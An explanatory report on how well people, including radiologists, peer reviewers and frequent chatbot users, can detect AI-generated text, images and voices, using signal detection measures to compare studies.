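# How long domain experts can reliably detect machine-generated work as models improve

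## What does it mean to detect machine-generated work, and how is it measured?

Source detection is the task of judging whether a person or an AI model made a piece of work, such as an essay, a research paper, an X-ray, a voice recording or a short story. Psychologists, computer scientists and physicians run experiments on it, usually by asking people to sort a mix of human-made and machine-made items. The field is young and growing fast. In the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) counted at least 16 new studies in the first three months of 2026.

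Much of the interest in detection comes from institutions that rely on specialists to vouch for documents, such as journals, universities and hospitals. They commonly assume that a specialist would notice if a machine had written a document. Experiments can test whether specialists do notice, and whether they continue to as models improve. But researchers report their results in several different units, so two results that look alike can mean quite different things.

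### Three questions and three kinds of skill

Source detection means judging whether a person or a machine produced a piece of work, which is a separate question from whether the work is good or correct. Ramos found that evaluators of personal statements and academic manuscripts often took AI-generated documents for human work and also rated them above the human ones. These evaluators were wrong about the source, but they may well have been right about the quality of the writing. Good writing doesn't guarantee correctness either, since a fluent radiology report can name the wrong vertebra whether a person or a machine wrote it.

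Three different skills might help with source detection. Subject expertise is training in the field the work belongs to, such as a radiologist's or a literary editor's. Model familiarity is experience with the output of AI models, which people gain by using them often. General perceptual ability is a knack for telling similar things of any kind apart. A surgeon who has never used a chatbot may have a great deal of subject expertise but no model familiarity.

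Experiments do not always separate the skills that may help people detect machine-generated text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) lists language proficiency, cognitive ability and familiarity with AI output as likely influences on detection. But its 19 judges were all native speakers with advanced training who worked on language models, so readers cannot tell which of these influences produced a high score.

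Evidence on perceptual ability comes mostly from studies of faces. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, found that people who are good at distinguishing visually similar objects are also good at spotting AI-generated faces. Intelligence, experience with AI and specialized face-recognition skill did not predict success, according to Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026). The result for face-recognition skill is in tension with research on "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, found that super-recognizers beat a typical sample by 15% at telling AI faces from real ones, but beat a group of motivated, higher-performing volunteers by only 7%,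 which suggests that effort explains part of the 15% gap.

People who are better at detecting AI-generated faces don't seem to be better at detecting AI-generated voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people on both and found no significant link. Scores on faces explained about 2% of the variation in scores on voices.

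### Sensitivity and criterion

If two editors read the same submissions and one flags twice as many as machine-made, she may be better at telling machine work from human work, or she may just need less evidence before she flags something. Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating that ability from that bias. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the same problem in radiology, where colleagues in the 1940s noticed that they classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers found that this was partly due to response bias, because some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported disease.

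Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a foggy street where someone may or may not be walking toward you. You combine a sound like footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into a single impression of how strong the evidence is. An editor with a suspicious manuscript similarly combines its phrasing, rhythm and references. The strength of that impression varies even among texts from the same source, human or machine, because some people write blandly and some machine prose is lively.

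Over many items, the judge's impressions form two bell-shaped curves, one for human work and one for machine-made work. If the judge has any ability to tell them apart, the machine curve is higher on the scale of suspicion, but the two usually overlap. The judge picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and says "machine" whenever an item seems more suspicious than that. The hit rate, H, is the share of machine-made items above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human-made items above it.

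In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the two curves have the same width and their peaks lie two standard deviations apart. A lenient criterion, half a standard deviation above the peak of the lower curve, yields 93% hits and 31% false alarms. If the judge becomes more cautious and moves the criterion up by one standard deviation, false alarms fall to about 7% and hits to 69%, although the judge's ability to discriminate stays the same.

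Two formulas recover the ability and the caution from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and 0 means no ability to tell human from machine work. The criterion, c, is 0 for a judge who favors neither answer, positive for one who is reluctant to say "machine" and negative for one who is inclined to say it. Some researchers, including Ivory and colleagues, define a hit as correctly identifying a human item, which reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

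The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Checking this requires judges to rate how sure they are as well as answer yes or no. The assumption may well fail for writing, since the work of many human authors could easily vary more than the work of a single model.

Training studies show why sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) should be measured separately. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed volunteers one face at a time. Ordinary volunteers recruited online caught 31% of the synthetic faces without training, and a similar group caught 51% after about five minutes of instruction and feedback. But d′ was −0.49 without training and −0.07 with it, and the latter is indistinguishable from guessing. Bias fell from 0.34 to zero, so part of the improvement came from a greater willingness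 to call faces synthetic.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after training, and their criterion did not shift significantly. The training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mix that could easily have taught them to label everything as AI-generated.

The untrained volunteers had a negative d′ because they judged synthetic faces real more often than they judged real faces real. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that a bias toward answering "human" cannot produce this result on its own, because it shifts the criterion equally for all items. A negative d′ means that whatever the judge takes as a sign of humanity is more common in the machine's work.

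### Two reviewers

Percent correct can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, reviewer A catches 80% of machine-generated papers and wrongly flags 20% of human-written ones, while reviewer B catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Correct when half the papers are machine-made | 80% | 77.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.90 |
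| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Accusations that are right when 5% of papers are machine-made | 17% | 39% |

For A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. For B, the values are 0.253 and −1.645, so d′ is 1.90 and c is 0.70. B is more sensitive than A, although she is less accurate. Her strictness lowers her accuracy on a balanced set of papers; with a neutral criterion, she would score about 83%, higher than A. If A flagged only 5% of human papers, as B does, A would catch about 52% of the machine-generated ones, compared with B's 60%.

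The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion a judge could adopt. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on the criterion the judge chose.

### One item or two

Some experimenters show judges a single item and ask whether a human or a machine made it. Others show a human item and a machine-made item together and ask which is which. The second task is easier because the judge can compare the two items and doesn't have to decide how much suspicion is enough to call one machine-made. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the share of correct answers in the paired task equals the area under the ROC curve in the single-item task. Reviewer A, who judges 80% of single papers correctly, should therefore pick the machine-made paper out of a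 pair 88% of the time.

Getting 75% correct is therefore a better result on single items than in pairs. On single items, with no bias, it corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35. In pairs it requires a d′ of only about 0.95 on the same scale, and a judge with a d′ of 1.35 would get 83% of the pairs right. Landy cautions that a d′ calculated within the paired task is √2 times as large as the single-item figure, so anyone comparing papers has to check which one the researchers report. Landy also cautions that people shown pairs still have a bias toward the first or second item.

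### When machine-made work is rare

In detection experiments, half the items are usually machine-made, but the proportion in an editor's inbox may be very different. Suppose 100 of 2,000 submissions (5%) are machine-made. Reviewer A correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 380 of the 1,900 human papers, so 17% of A's flags are correct. Reviewer B flags 60 machine-made papers and 95 human ones, so 39% of her flags are correct. Statisticians call this percentage the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, the proportion of items that are machine-made, as well as on the reviewer.

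Most of B's advantage here comes from her strictness. If A cut the false alarms to 5%, about 35% of A's accusations would be right, and B's greater skill at telling the papers apart adds only four points to that. In Landy's account, an ideal judge should demand stronger evidence when the target is rarer. If both kinds of error were equally bad, A would do best at this base rate to flag a paper only when the evidence was at least 19 times as likely to come from a machine-made paper as from a human one. About two in three accusations would then be right, but A would catch only 18% of the machine-made papers. Landy reports that people usually move their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough. Rarity can also change how attentively a reviewer reads, an effect these calculations leave out.

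### What "reliably" could mean

Researchers often use "reliable" to mean only "above chance", which is a weak standard. In an experiment by Ivory and colleagues, 172 participants classified 54% of voices correctly. With that many participants, the result was highly statistically significant, but a d′ of 0.20 would be useless to anyone deciding whether a particular recording was genuine.

An accusation of misconduct needs much more, above all a low false-alarm rate. How low that rate should be depends partly on values. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Likewise, if an editor tells reviewers to be sure before they accuse, the reviewers will falsely accuse fewer authors but miss more machine-generated papers.

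The most demanding sense of detection, an ability that holds up across generators (the AI models that produce the items), matters most for judging how long experts can be relied on. A detection score always depends on both the judge and the generator. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) ran paired-choice tests with more than 3,800 people. When asked to pick the AI's answer, people reached a d′ of 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against the newer GPT-5; when asked to pick the human's answer, they reached 1.10 and 0.27. In an image study that Ramos reviewed, participants caught 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from one particular generator.

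As generators improve, people also mistake more human work for machine-generated work. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of listeners. The group that heard them among generic AI voices called 19% of the human recordings AI-generated, compared with 38% for the group that heard them among clones of the speakers' own voices.

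### Common faults in the experiments

Panels of experts tend to be small because experts are expensive. In one study in the review by Ramos, two expert poets scored 100% because both identified the AI-generated poem, but two people guessing at even odds would both be right one time in four. Most of the reviewed studies also pooled all the answers and gave no figures for individual judges, which hides differences between them. If a panel of ten averages 60%, each judge may be right about 60% of the time, or eight may be guessing while two are always right.

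Small sets of items cause a similar problem, especially for the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who flags none of 20 human-written papers as machine-generated could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Short excerpts offer fewer clues than whole works. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that software detectors, which label text as human-made or machine-made, do poorly on short segments. It is less certain that short length hinders people. Laubrock mentions an experiment in which participants distinguished students' short chat messages from AI imitations with an area under the curve of 0.82.

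The judge's task is too easy if the experimenter only asks a model for a natural-sounding message. For those imitations, Laubrock started with that request, then gave the models samples of the student's own writing to copy, and finally had them revise the results after students pointed out what still sounded like AI.

The human items can also be flawed. Laubrock concedes that nobody can determine whether some of the students used AI to write their "human" messages. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of 2.49. If one in ten of the supposedly human texts is machine-made, the judge will rightly flag most of those, but the experimenter will score those correct flags as false alarms, and the measured d′ will drop to about 1.99. Cleaning the human items can also make detection harder. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and hesitations from both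 the human and the artificial recordings, which made the comparison fair but took away cues that listeners would have had in an ordinary recording.

Finally, many reports give the hit rate, or its complement, but leave out the false alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. The hit rate was therefore 23%, but the passage doesn't give the rate at which participants took real people for machines. If that rate was also 23%, they could not tell the two apart, but if it was only 5%, their d′ was about 0.9, higher than that of ordinary listeners or viewers in several of the experiments above.

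## Do subject experts detect machine-made work better than laypeople?

A radiologist who spots three quarters of fake X-rays has an advantage only if people without her training would spot fewer. Most studies of experts don't test laypeople, so the comparison usually has to come from separate research on the general public.

### How well laypeople do

Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They define a deepfake as any audio, image, text or video made with AI to pass as real. They ran their last search in October 2024, so their averages describe how people did against models now several generations old.

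| Medium | Average accuracy | Confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38–83% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37–66% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 49–62% | 67 |

The preprint was titled *As good as chance*, a stronger claim than these intervals justify. The audio interval, for instance, is compatible with guessing or with being right four times in five. In the published version, the authors say more carefully that detection was not significantly above chance.

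The preprint also reports an odds ratio of 0.64, which it converts to a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. This seems to contradict the 55.5%, but the two figures can both be correct if people tend to judge items real. Someone who catches 39% of fakes and correctly accepts 72% of real items gets 55.5% right on a balanced set, with a d′ of about 0.3.

There is other evidence of that lean, at least for faces. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found that people were right 56.1% of the time, which was above chance, and were significantly more accurate on real faces than on fake ones. Movement may help people. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that participants performed at chance on still photos of faces, where software reached 97% accuracy, but beat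 the software on videos, where it fell to chance.

Ramos covered more recent work, 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026, and found accuracies from 28% to 100%. Both ends of that range are weak evidence. The 28% is the estimated chance that a language instructor would recognize a machine translation, which is a hit rate without a corresponding false-alarm rate. The 100% comes from two poets who judged a single AI-generated poem.

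The studies differed too much in design for Ramos to pool their results, so Ramos checked whether the confidence interval for each of 34 estimates lay entirely above 50%. It did for all three voice estimates, three of the seven image estimates and two of the 24 text estimates. Diel and colleagues' averages were also highest for voice, followed by images and then text.

However, the order is less certain than it looks. Ramos calculated each interval from the number of judges and ignored how many items each of them judged. One reason to do this is that one person's answers are not independent of each other, but it means that a very small panel can't pass. Even if two judges both have perfect scores, the interval starts at 34%. Ten of the 30 studies had 20 judges or fewer, and all ten were about text, which put text at a disadvantage. The voice result rests on only three studies. In a study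 Ramos did not include, Ivory and colleagues found 54% for voices, which is no better than a typical result for text. Ramos also searched a single database and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a large recent study of news, found that people on average placed machine texts and human texts at about the same point on a slider from "machine" to "human". The study collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on an online platform called JudgeGPT. Participants used a second slider to rate each text from "fake" to "legitimate", because who wrote a story does not determine whether it is true. Six models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, wrote the machine texts, and none of them stood out on the source slider.

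But about 98% of the texts were machine-made. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human texts. The margin of error would then be roughly ±0.3 standard deviations, enough to hide the small ability that other studies find. The counts are also hard to reconcile. Loth and colleagues report that each participant judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, over twice as many as they analyzed.

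The lopsided mix also affects their finding that "domain expertise" predicts accuracy (r = 0.35). They measured expertise by asking people how familiar they were with fake news, which is very different from training in a subject. When nearly every text is machine-made, a participant who suspects everything will look accurate, so the people who knew about fake news may simply have been more willing to answer "machine".

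*TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, tested 214 participants using a balanced set of 500 texts in ten genres. Participants were correct about 59% of the time and leaned slightly toward answering "human". Structured, factual texts were easier to identify than more complex genres. An accuracy of 59% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46, so a fair baseline for laypeople is between 50% and 60%, or a d′ between 0 and 0.5.

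### Radiologists

Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from 12 centers in six countries, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists had between 0 and 40 years of experience.

In the first phase, the researchers concealed the purpose of the study. The radiologists diagnosed 154 X-rays of various body parts and rated their technical quality. Half of the X-rays were authentic, and GPT-4o had generated the rest. When the researchers asked whether anything seemed unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists said some of the images were AI-generated. News reports give this proportion as 41%, which is easy to mistake for the share of fake images that the radiologists caught.

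The researchers then revealed that some X-rays were synthetic and asked the radiologists to sort them. Mean accuracy was 75%, with a confidence interval from 68% to 81%, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. On a separate set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, a specialized Stanford model, accuracy was 70%. The difference was not statistically significant.

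An accuracy of 75% means a d′ of at least 1.35, and more if the readers favored one answer. Individual scores on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92%, or a d′ from about 0.4 to 2.8 for unbiased readers. The lowest-scoring radiologist did no better than the average participant in the *TURING* study, although the materials were quite different. GPT-4o, the best AI model on the radiologists' test, scored 85%, above the radiologists' mean but below their best score.

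Years of experience did not predict performance. With 17 readers, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Specialists in bones and muscles did significantly better than other radiologists, which makes sense because many of the flaws in the fake images were in bones. Tordjman describes bones that were too smooth, spines that were too straight, lungs that were too symmetrical and blood vessels that were too uniform. Fractures were unusually clean and often ran through only one side of the bone.

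The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and fake X-rays, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. A radiologist could therefore identify a fracture correctly without noticing that the X-ray was fake.

A larger study supports these results. Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh showed 182 radiologists ten real images and 20 made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that they had adapted to medical images. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, the participants caught 75.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the real images, which gives a d′ of 1.64. Again, years of experience made no difference, and this sample was large enough to make that result informative. Familiarity with AI did not help either. Radiologists who specialized in the relevant area were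 right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the others.

The radiologists in that study did better on X-rays (91%) and ultrasound (88%) than on MRI (77%) and CT (70%), and one synthetic CT scan of a head fooled about three quarters of them. But the study used 30 images, so each of these percentages depends on a few images.

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested four radiologists on chest X-rays from newer OpenAI and Google image models. The radiologists caught only 45.0% of the fakes but wrongly flagged only 7.6% of the real X-rays, which gives a d′ of 1.31 and a criterion of 0.78. With a neutral criterion and a balanced set, radiologists with this sensitivity would be right about 74% of the time, much like Tordjman's. The four radiologists' result looks much worse because they were very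 reluctant to call anything synthetic, doing so for 38% of the images although 80% were synthetic.

The four readers differed a great deal. Of the 320 most convincing fakes, the reader with four years of experience caught 15 and the one with 13 years caught 146. The two most senior readers, with 16 and 20 years, fell in between. Wang and colleagues then showed each reader the fakes they had missed, this time beside a real X-ray. Success rates on the OpenAI images now followed seniority exactly, at 98%, 92%, 72% and 61% from the most experienced reader to the least. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, and each saw a different set of missed images, but experience may help more when a doctor has a real image to compare.

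Experts on other kinds of scientific image have done no better than guessing. Five radiology experts who examined generated brain scans in *Generative AI for spatial tumor growth on MRI* scored 53%, and they called about two thirds of all the scans generated, the opposite of the caution Wang and colleagues found. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a survey of 250 scientists in which experts' accuracy on microscope images was 40–51%. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 researchers with doctorates and more than five years' experience, all active peer reviewers, on tumor photographs and western blots, which are standard images showing which proteins a sample contains. The researchers called 38.5% of both the forgeries and the authentic images fake, so their d′ was zero.

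### The same images with and without training

None of these experiments tested laypeople on the same pictures, so we can't tell how much of the experts' success came from expertise. *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) compared experts with laypeople. The researchers chose histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, because people have either seen many such images or never seen one.

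Researchers recruited German undergraduates, 526 with experience of histology and 290 without, so that the groups would be similar in age and education. Each student saw eight genuine images of mouse kidney tissue and eight that the researchers had made with Stable Diffusion. Students without experience classified 54.5% of the images correctly (d′, a measure of sensitivity, was 0.23), and those with experience classified 69.3% correctly (d′ was 1.01). Neither group noticeably favored one answer, so the gap reflects a difference in sensitivity.

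Ten of the experienced students got all 16 images right, about five times the number expected from their group's average, and nobody in the other group did. The experienced students also took slightly longer over each image, and Hartung and colleagues suggest they were searching more actively for flaws.

The title calls these students experts, but they were mostly undergraduates who had taken courses in the subject, and Hartung and colleagues acknowledge that a working pathologist might do better. The students also chose their own fields, so the groups may differ in more than their exposure to histology. Still, this is the clearest evidence that familiarity with a kind of material helps people detect its source, and it suggests that even fairly modest familiarity can help.

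### Teachers, admissions readers and peer reviewers

Experts who judge writing have mostly done worse than radiologists. In a study covered by Ramos's review, Fiedler and Döpke gave 63 university lecturers excerpts in the style of German theses. The lecturers recognized 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, a d′ of 0.53, barely above the lay baseline. Sixty trainee teachers who judged essays in the style of 17-year-olds scored 49.9%. Seven university instructors who judged a mix of real and machine-made student questions about video lectures also scored close to chance.

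Medical educators had no more success with exam answers. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal*, they correctly identified 9 of 20 answers from Microsoft's Copilot and wrongly suspected 21 of 48 student answers, for a d′ of 0.03.

In another study from Ramos's review, Jain gave 20 oral and facial surgeons complete manuscripts of about 2,500 words. They identified the source correctly only 54% of the time, although knowing the conventions of a narrow specialty might give peer reviewers an advantage. *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* found a similar result with shorter texts and older models. Eight reviewers for spine journals, each with over ten years in the field, flagged 62 of 128 machine-made abstracts and 49 of 112 human ones, a d′ of 0.12. In an early study, 72 linguists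 identified the authorship of research abstracts correctly 38.9% of the time, according to PsyPost.

Results for admissions readers are the most contradictory. In *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two people who rate applicants to a physical-therapy program identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Yet 17 readers for a medical school scored 56% in a study by Vaccaro and colleagues, and eight spine surgeons could not tell real fellowship applicants' statements from ChatGPT's. *Comparison of Internal Medicine Residency Application Personal Statements Generated by GPT 4*, however, concludes that experienced faculty can reliably tell applicants' statements from AI-generated ones.

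Retina specialists in a Brazilian study also did well. Bulla, Scocco and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, took 20 questions viewers had posted on a YouTube channel about eye disease and collected answers from four doctors and four chatbots. Two other retina specialists then judged every answer. They correctly identified machine-made answers in 112 of 160 judgments and mistook human answers for machine-made ones in only six of 160, for an overall accuracy of 83%.

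The table lists the studies that report both rates. The d′ and c values come from pooled answers, which tends to make d′ somewhat lower than the average of the individual judges' d′ values.

| Judges | Material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 students without experience (Hartung and colleagues) | Kidney tissue | 55% | 46% | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| 526 students with experience (Hartung and colleagues) | Kidney tissue | 69% | 31% | 1.01 | 0.00 |
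| 182 radiologists (AuntMinnie) | Medical scans | 75% | 17% | 1.64 | 0.15 |
| 4 radiologists (Wang and colleagues) | Chest X-rays | 45% | 8% | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| 24 biomedical researchers (Luo and colleagues) | Altered research images | 39% | 39% | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 63 lecturers (Ramos) | Thesis excerpts | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 2 retina specialists (Bulla and colleagues) | Answers to patients | 70% | 4% | 2.30 | 0.63 |

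### Why the results differ so much

Small panels account for some of the spread in scores. The highest scores for text come from pairs of judges, and a pair's average depends heavily on who is in it. Two of Tordjman's 17 radiologists, for example, could have averaged close to 60% or close to 90%. Scores of 97% and 99% over a whole set of personal statements are not luck, and they show that some experts can detect some machine-generated text, but they are a poor guide to how well another admissions reader would do.

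The method used to make the fakes probably matters more. Wang and colleagues generated half their synthetic X-rays from a written description alone and half by having the model alter a real, healthy X-ray. Radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text and 34.0% of those made from a real image. At the same false-alarm rate, d′ falls from about 1.6 to 1.0. A model that starts from a real X-ray can keep much of the original's anatomy and grain, which leaves fewer flaws to find.

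Luo and colleagues went further. They told ChatGPT to reverse the results in published figures while preserving the background, tried five to ten times for each image and discarded the failures. A forger would do the same, so the test is realistic, but the reviewers saw only the best forgeries. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognized almost every picture from CycleGAN, an older type of generator, as AI-generated. They mistook more than three quarters of those from diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, for real photographs or edited versions of them. Their level of experience made little difference.

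Something similar may explain the disagreement among admissions readers. Vaccaro and colleagues had ChatGPT write each statement from a summary of a real applicant's essay, so the statements contained real people's experiences. A model given only a general request must invent a life story, and an experienced reader may have seen that story many times. No experiment has given the same readers both kinds of statement, so this explanation remains a guess.

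Text length is a less convincing explanation, since Jain's surgeons had 2,500 words to judge and were still near chance. However, length can itself be a clue. In the retina study, the doctors' answers had a median of 47 words, while the chatbots' medians ran from about 98 to 240, even though the researchers had asked the models to be fairly succinct. A judge could have done well by calling every long answer machine-generated.

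The two specialists evidently used more than length to judge the answers. Claude 3's answers were about four times as long as the doctors', yet the specialists judged 45% of them to be human, a higher share than for Gemini, whose answers were half as long. They were best at spotting ConsensusGPT, a search tool that cited journal articles to members of the public. The human answers also contained clues, such as a doctor suggesting a consultation to a worried viewer and asking her to share the channel's videos.

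That reply also earned the lowest possible score for quality. An expert who is asked where a text came from will naturally notice how good it is, and this can help or mislead. In the internal-medicine study, quality was a useful clue because the faculty rated the authentic statements higher on average and the 20 best were all authentic. But treating higher quality as a sign of human authorship would have misled the evaluators in Ramos's review who preferred the AI-generated documents. In the retina study, the specialists rated most of the chatbots above the doctors and still identified the sources well. Bulla and colleagues suggest that the completeness of the chatbots' answers may have revealed their source. Skill at judging quality therefore helps only if the expert also knows whether the machine is likely to be better or worse than a person at the task.

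### What subject knowledge adds

Subject knowledge helps most with material that laypeople rarely see. Someone who has never looked at kidney tissue can't tell whether a cell is in the wrong place, and a few courses in histology raised students' sensitivity (d′) by almost 0.8. The benefit seems to come early. Among radiologists, who have all seen thousands of images, additional years of experience brought no measurable improvement in a sample of 182, and a relevant specialty added about four percentage points.

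Even for images, experts' advantage depends on whether the machine makes mistakes they know how to recognize. Bone specialists noticed badly rendered bones, but peer reviewers looking at an altered western blot saw a mostly genuine image with a false but biologically plausible result, which their training didn't help them detect. Luo and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for biological inconsistencies, such as a tumor that grows impossibly fast, instead of digital flaws. This would make better use of reviewers' expertise, although a careful forger could avoid those errors too.

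The case for subject expertise is much weaker with prose. Every literate adult has read a great deal of human writing, so experts start with less of an advantage. Their extra knowledge is mostly about content, which a model can get right while still writing like a model. Lecturers, surgeons and medical examiners have generally performed at or near the lay baseline when judging writing from their own fields. Technical writing that outsiders can't follow is a partial exception. In a study of spine MRI reports in Ramos's review, five medical readers averaged 78%, and those outside radiology had the most trouble telling the reports apart.

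The best results for prose come from people who are familiar with language models, not necessarily with the subject. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, 19 judges who all worked on language models averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages and nine subject areas, and they can hardly have been experts in all nine subjects. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested five frequent users of AI models, whose majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300.

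## Why do people who use AI models often detect their writing so well?

Most of the evidence that using AI models helps people detect their writing comes from one small experiment. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 short non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Half were written by people and came from eight American publications, including the New York Times, National Geographic and Scientific American. For each of these, the researchers gave a model the title, subtitle, publication name and a target length, and had it write its own version, so the human and machine articles covered the same topics.

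The judges read the articles in five batches of 60, with 30 of each kind in random order. They did not see the titles or know that every article had a counterpart. For each article, they gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, and wrote a paragraph of explanation. The researchers never told them which answers were correct.

### Using AI and working with prose

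OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first batch. Five people who regularly used AI models for writing caught 92.7% of them and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the human articles, a d′ of about 3.2. Four people who did not use AI for writing caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 51.7%, a d′ of about 0.1. (Elsewhere the paper gives the false-alarm rates as 3.3% and 52.5%. The five judges' individual rates average 3.3%, but the difference is too small to matter.)

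The two groups were almost equally confident, at 4.39 and 4.03 out of 5, so an editor would learn very little about which reviewers to believe by asking how sure they are. Differences in effort probably don't explain the gap in accuracy, since everyone did the same task and had to justify every answer in writing.

The five successful judges, three editors and proofreaders, a content writer and a language teacher, all used AI in their work with text. Neither frequent use of AI nor work with text was enough by itself. One of the four unsuccessful judges worked in finance and operations and used AI models every day, but not for writing, while three of the successful judges used them only weekly. The other unsuccessful judges were a writer, a copywriter who also tutored English, and someone who did editing and transcription, and they had used AI a few times at most.

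This suggests an explanation, although with only nine people it is a guess. Someone who asks a chatbot for drafts and fixes them knows where the drafts came from and reads them looking for faults. After a few hundred drafts, that person has seen as many correctly labeled examples of machine prose. A finance worker who asks a chatbot for figures also gets plenty of machine prose, but has little reason to notice how it is written.

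### Five batches, five judges

Only the five successful judges read the other four batches, each of which made the task harder in a different way. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine articles in the second batch. For the third, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study that reasons at length before it answers.

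For the last batch, the researchers paid each judge $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader using the guidebook. This is called humanizing. They also gave the model examples of human and machine articles and revised the method until the results could fool Russell.

The table shows each judge's hit rate, with the false-alarm rate in parentheses.

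| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| Judge 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| Judge 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| Judge 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Judge 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
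| Average | 93% (3%) | 94% (10%) | 95% (4%) | 79% (3%) | 74% (7%) |
| Majority vote | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Most people cite the result that the majority vote made only one mistake. But individual judges were less reliable. Judge 3 caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased articles, but only five of the 30 by o1-pro and none of the humanized ones. In the last batch, the only article this judge called machine-made was written by a person. An organization that had hired Judge 3 alone, because of excellent results in three earlier batches, would have had no warning of this decline.

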